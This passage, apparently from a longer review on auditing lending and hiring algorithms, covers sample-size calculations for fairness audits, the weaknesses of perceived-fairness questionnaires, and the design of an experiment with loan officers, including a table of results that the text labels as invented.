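An audit that measures the right thing can still miss a disparity if it covers too few cases. The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of cases an auditor needs. For two groups of equal size with approval rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the number per group is

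$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, meaning that a fair model would fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power. If a lender approves 50% of men and 47% of women,

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.2500 + 0.2491}{0.0009} \approx 4{,}350$$

The auditor needs about 4,350 men and 4,350 women. With 100 of each, the test would detect the difference only about 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. It would also miss a gap between 50% and 40% about 70% of the time, and that is the largest gap the four-fifths rule allows when the higher approval rate is 50%. Even if the 200 cases showed identical approval rates, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 14 points in either direction.

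If the auditor samples applicants at random and only 10% belong to the minority, the same test requires about 24,000 people instead of 8,700, because it needs enough minority applicants to estimate their approval rate. Comparing wrongful refusals also takes more applicants than comparing approvals, because only applicants who would have repaid count. If half would have repaid, the auditor needs twice as many applicants to compare refusal rates of 50% and 47% among them. In an example by Singh and colleagues that uses census data, a test of this kind needed about 1.6 times as many cases as a test of demographic parity.

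*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that when a subgroup is small, the data may not provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it would refuse all three members of a subgroup by chance one time in eight. An auditor looking for bias against a narrow group, such as older women from one ethnic minority, may have too few cases to rule out chance.

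An audit can also miss a difference between groups because of the software it uses. *FairTree* (2026) reports simulated audits of 100 to 1,000 cases under 24 conditions, 20 of which included a real difference between two groups in the size of a model's errors. An existing tool called SliceLine, at its default setting, detected none of these differences. In another simulation with 500 cases, one statistical test was still likely to detect a real difference when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while another was unlikely to detect one whatever the minority's share.

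An auditor who wants to certify that a model is fair should therefore reverse the usual test, which assumes there is no gap until the data show otherwise. Under that test, a lender benefits from a small sample because it makes a real gap harder to detect. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies auditing their own models could instead assume that the gap exceeds a stated tolerance, and conclude that the model is fair only if the data rule this out. If the tolerance is 3 points, 200 cases are too few to rule out a larger gap, whatever the results.

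### Why paired inputs need fewer cases

Paired inputs, such as two copies of a resume with different names, need fewer cases because the copies have the same qualifications. When an auditor compares different men and women, some of the variation in decisions comes from differences in their jobs, debts and incomes. With pairs, those differences cancel out, and only the applications whose decision flips add noise. If $q$ is the share of pairs that flip and $d$ is the difference in approval rates, the number of pairs needed is roughly

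$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{q - d^2}{d^2}$$

For a difference of 3 points with 10% of the pairs flipping, the formula gives about 860 pairs. If the two decisions in each pair were as unrelated as decisions about two strangers, half of the pairs would flip, and the formula would again give about 4,350. Auditing a model that answers inconsistently takes more pairs, because random flips also raise $q$.

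However, paired tests measure only the effects of what the auditor changes. In the career-gap example, even a million pairs that differed only in group would not reveal the disparity. The rest of the test must also be realistic, or it may miss gaps like those in the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks.

### What fairness questionnaires ask

Many questionnaires borrow from research on fairness at work. *It is Giving Major Satisfaction* (2024), a study of software workers, describes the best-known source, a set of 20 questions that Colquitt developed in 2001. They cover distributive, procedural, informational and interpersonal fairness, the last of which concerns respectful treatment. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) asks, for example, whether hiring decisions in the respondent's country treat candidates with respect. It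 then repeats the questions, asking respondents to imagine that employers there use an algorithm. Comparing the two sets of answers is more informative than a single rating, because an algorithm that scores 3 out of 5 may be an improvement on current hiring that scores 2.

Most studies use less careful measures. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5* (2025), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues looked at 43 studies of perceived fairness. Nineteen used a single question, 15 reused or adapted earlier questionnaires, and only one partly checked whether its questions measured what the researchers intended.

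Tolsdorf and colleagues also adapted questions about workplace fairness to AI chatbots and tested them on 122 Americans. The ten statements included "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots are just" and a claim that the chatbots' explanations are thorough. Answers about different kinds of fairness should form separate clusters, but these formed only one, so a researcher could not tell whether a high score reflected good explanations or good outcomes. They suspect that other studies have the same problem. But their respondents were judging chatbots in general, and the distinction may be clearer for a specific decision. Yurrita and colleagues, who asked about a single loan refusal, found that explanations affected ratings of the information and the procedure differently.

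Attempts to standardise the questions are at an early stage. The questionnaire by Rasel and colleagues covers taxi fares, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. They wrote it in Bangla and English for 450 to 500 people in Bangladesh, because most research on fairness comes from Western countries. They tried it on eight to ten people and revised it, but were still collecting data when they described it. Nobody has yet shown that its questions measure fairness reliably, and few would apply directly to loans or job applications.

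*Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2025) instead proposes a general definition, based on earlier theories and discussions with nine developers. It divides perceived fairness into transparency, accountability and representativeness, and leaves the questionnaire for later. The definition counts explainability as part of transparency, so in a study that used it, adding an explanation could raise a system's fairness score even if nobody thought its decisions were any fairer.

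Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) developed a validated questionnaire in three studies to measure general attitudes to algorithmic decisions, including whether people believe such systems are objective, ethical and good at their task. Researchers could use it to check whether people who already distrust algorithms react differently to explanations. It is less suitable for judging whether a particular refusal was fair.

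### Why perceived fairness still matters

In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that perceived fairness is more than a poor substitute for measured outcomes. They say a system can satisfy every chosen fairness formula and still fail because the people it affects do not trust it or accept it as legitimate. They propose that a system is fair only if auditors can verify its formal properties and the people subject to its decisions judge it to be fair.

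Lindermayr and colleagues try to explain why the two can differ. They propose that people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. Someone with time and motivation may study the information closely, while others rely on superficial cues. That would fit the German finding that an empty reference to the regulations made refusals seem fairer. The project is still theoretical and has no data. The researchers plan to hold workshops and interviews, then run surveys and experiments.

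Perceptions also influence what people do. *Perceived algorithmic fairness* (Ochmann et al., 2024), a study of 801 people in a simulated online job application, describes perceptions of fairness as critical to individual choices. If qualified women do not apply because they expect an employer's algorithm to reject them, they will be missing from the employer's records, so an audit that compares applicants' acceptance rates will not detect the loss.

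People are also more likely to contest a decision they think is unfair, but this part of the defence does not support raising fairness ratings in every case. An explanation that persuades a wrongly refused applicant that the decision was fair may strengthen the lender's legitimacy while removing her reason to appeal. Requiring that the people affected judge a system to be fair is therefore useful only if they are well informed. Lindermayr and colleagues also want to encourage well-informed judgments.

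### A study that would catch the failures

A better experiment would use two real lending models, one with a known disparity and one without, and files on applicants whose repayment records the researchers know. Each loan officer would work with one of the models. Some would see only its recommendations, others would also see its actual explanations, and a third group would see a plain statement of its error rates for women and men. All the officers would judge the same files, so that luck and differences between files affected every condition equally.

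The researchers would then record decisions, overrides and ratings separately for each group of applicants. The following results for the biased model are invented and cover 200 women and 200 men, with half of each group creditworthy. In every condition, the officers approve 50% of the men and wrongly refuse 10% of the creditworthy men.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation | With disclosure |
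|---|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Creditworthy women refused | 30% | 25% | 14% |
| Corrective overrides | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Detrimental overrides | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Correct decisions about all applicants | 85% | 82.5% | 88% |

Judged by approval rates alone, the explanation and the disclosure would look equally successful. The overrides show that officers who saw the explanation approved more women but chose which ones no better than chance, while officers who saw the disclosure mostly picked out the women the model had misjudged. Real results might favour the explanation instead, and the design would show that too. The model without a disparity is a check, because officers who override it just as often are reacting to the display rather than to bias.

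Ratings and decisions can influence each other, so a separate group could rate the same material without making decisions. The disclosure also warns officers to look for bias, so another condition should give a general warning without figures. This would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the information.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. To detect a 10-point change in the gap between women's and men's approval rates, it would need up to 785 decisions about each sex in each condition. With two models and three kinds of information, that is about 9,400 decisions, or 470 officers judging 20 files each. It would need more if each officer's decisions resembled one another, and still more to include the condition with a general warning. Detecting a 3-point change would take 11 times as many decisions.

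A companion study could show applicants the same decisions and let them appeal. If an explanation raised the appeal rate from 10% to 30% among people the model had wrongly refused, and left it at 10% among those it had rightly refused, it would have helped applicants recognise mistakes. If both rates rose to 30%, it would have encouraged appeals without helping people judge whether they had a good case. The researchers would also have to compare these rates between women and men, since an explanation that only one group can use may lead to corrections only for that group.
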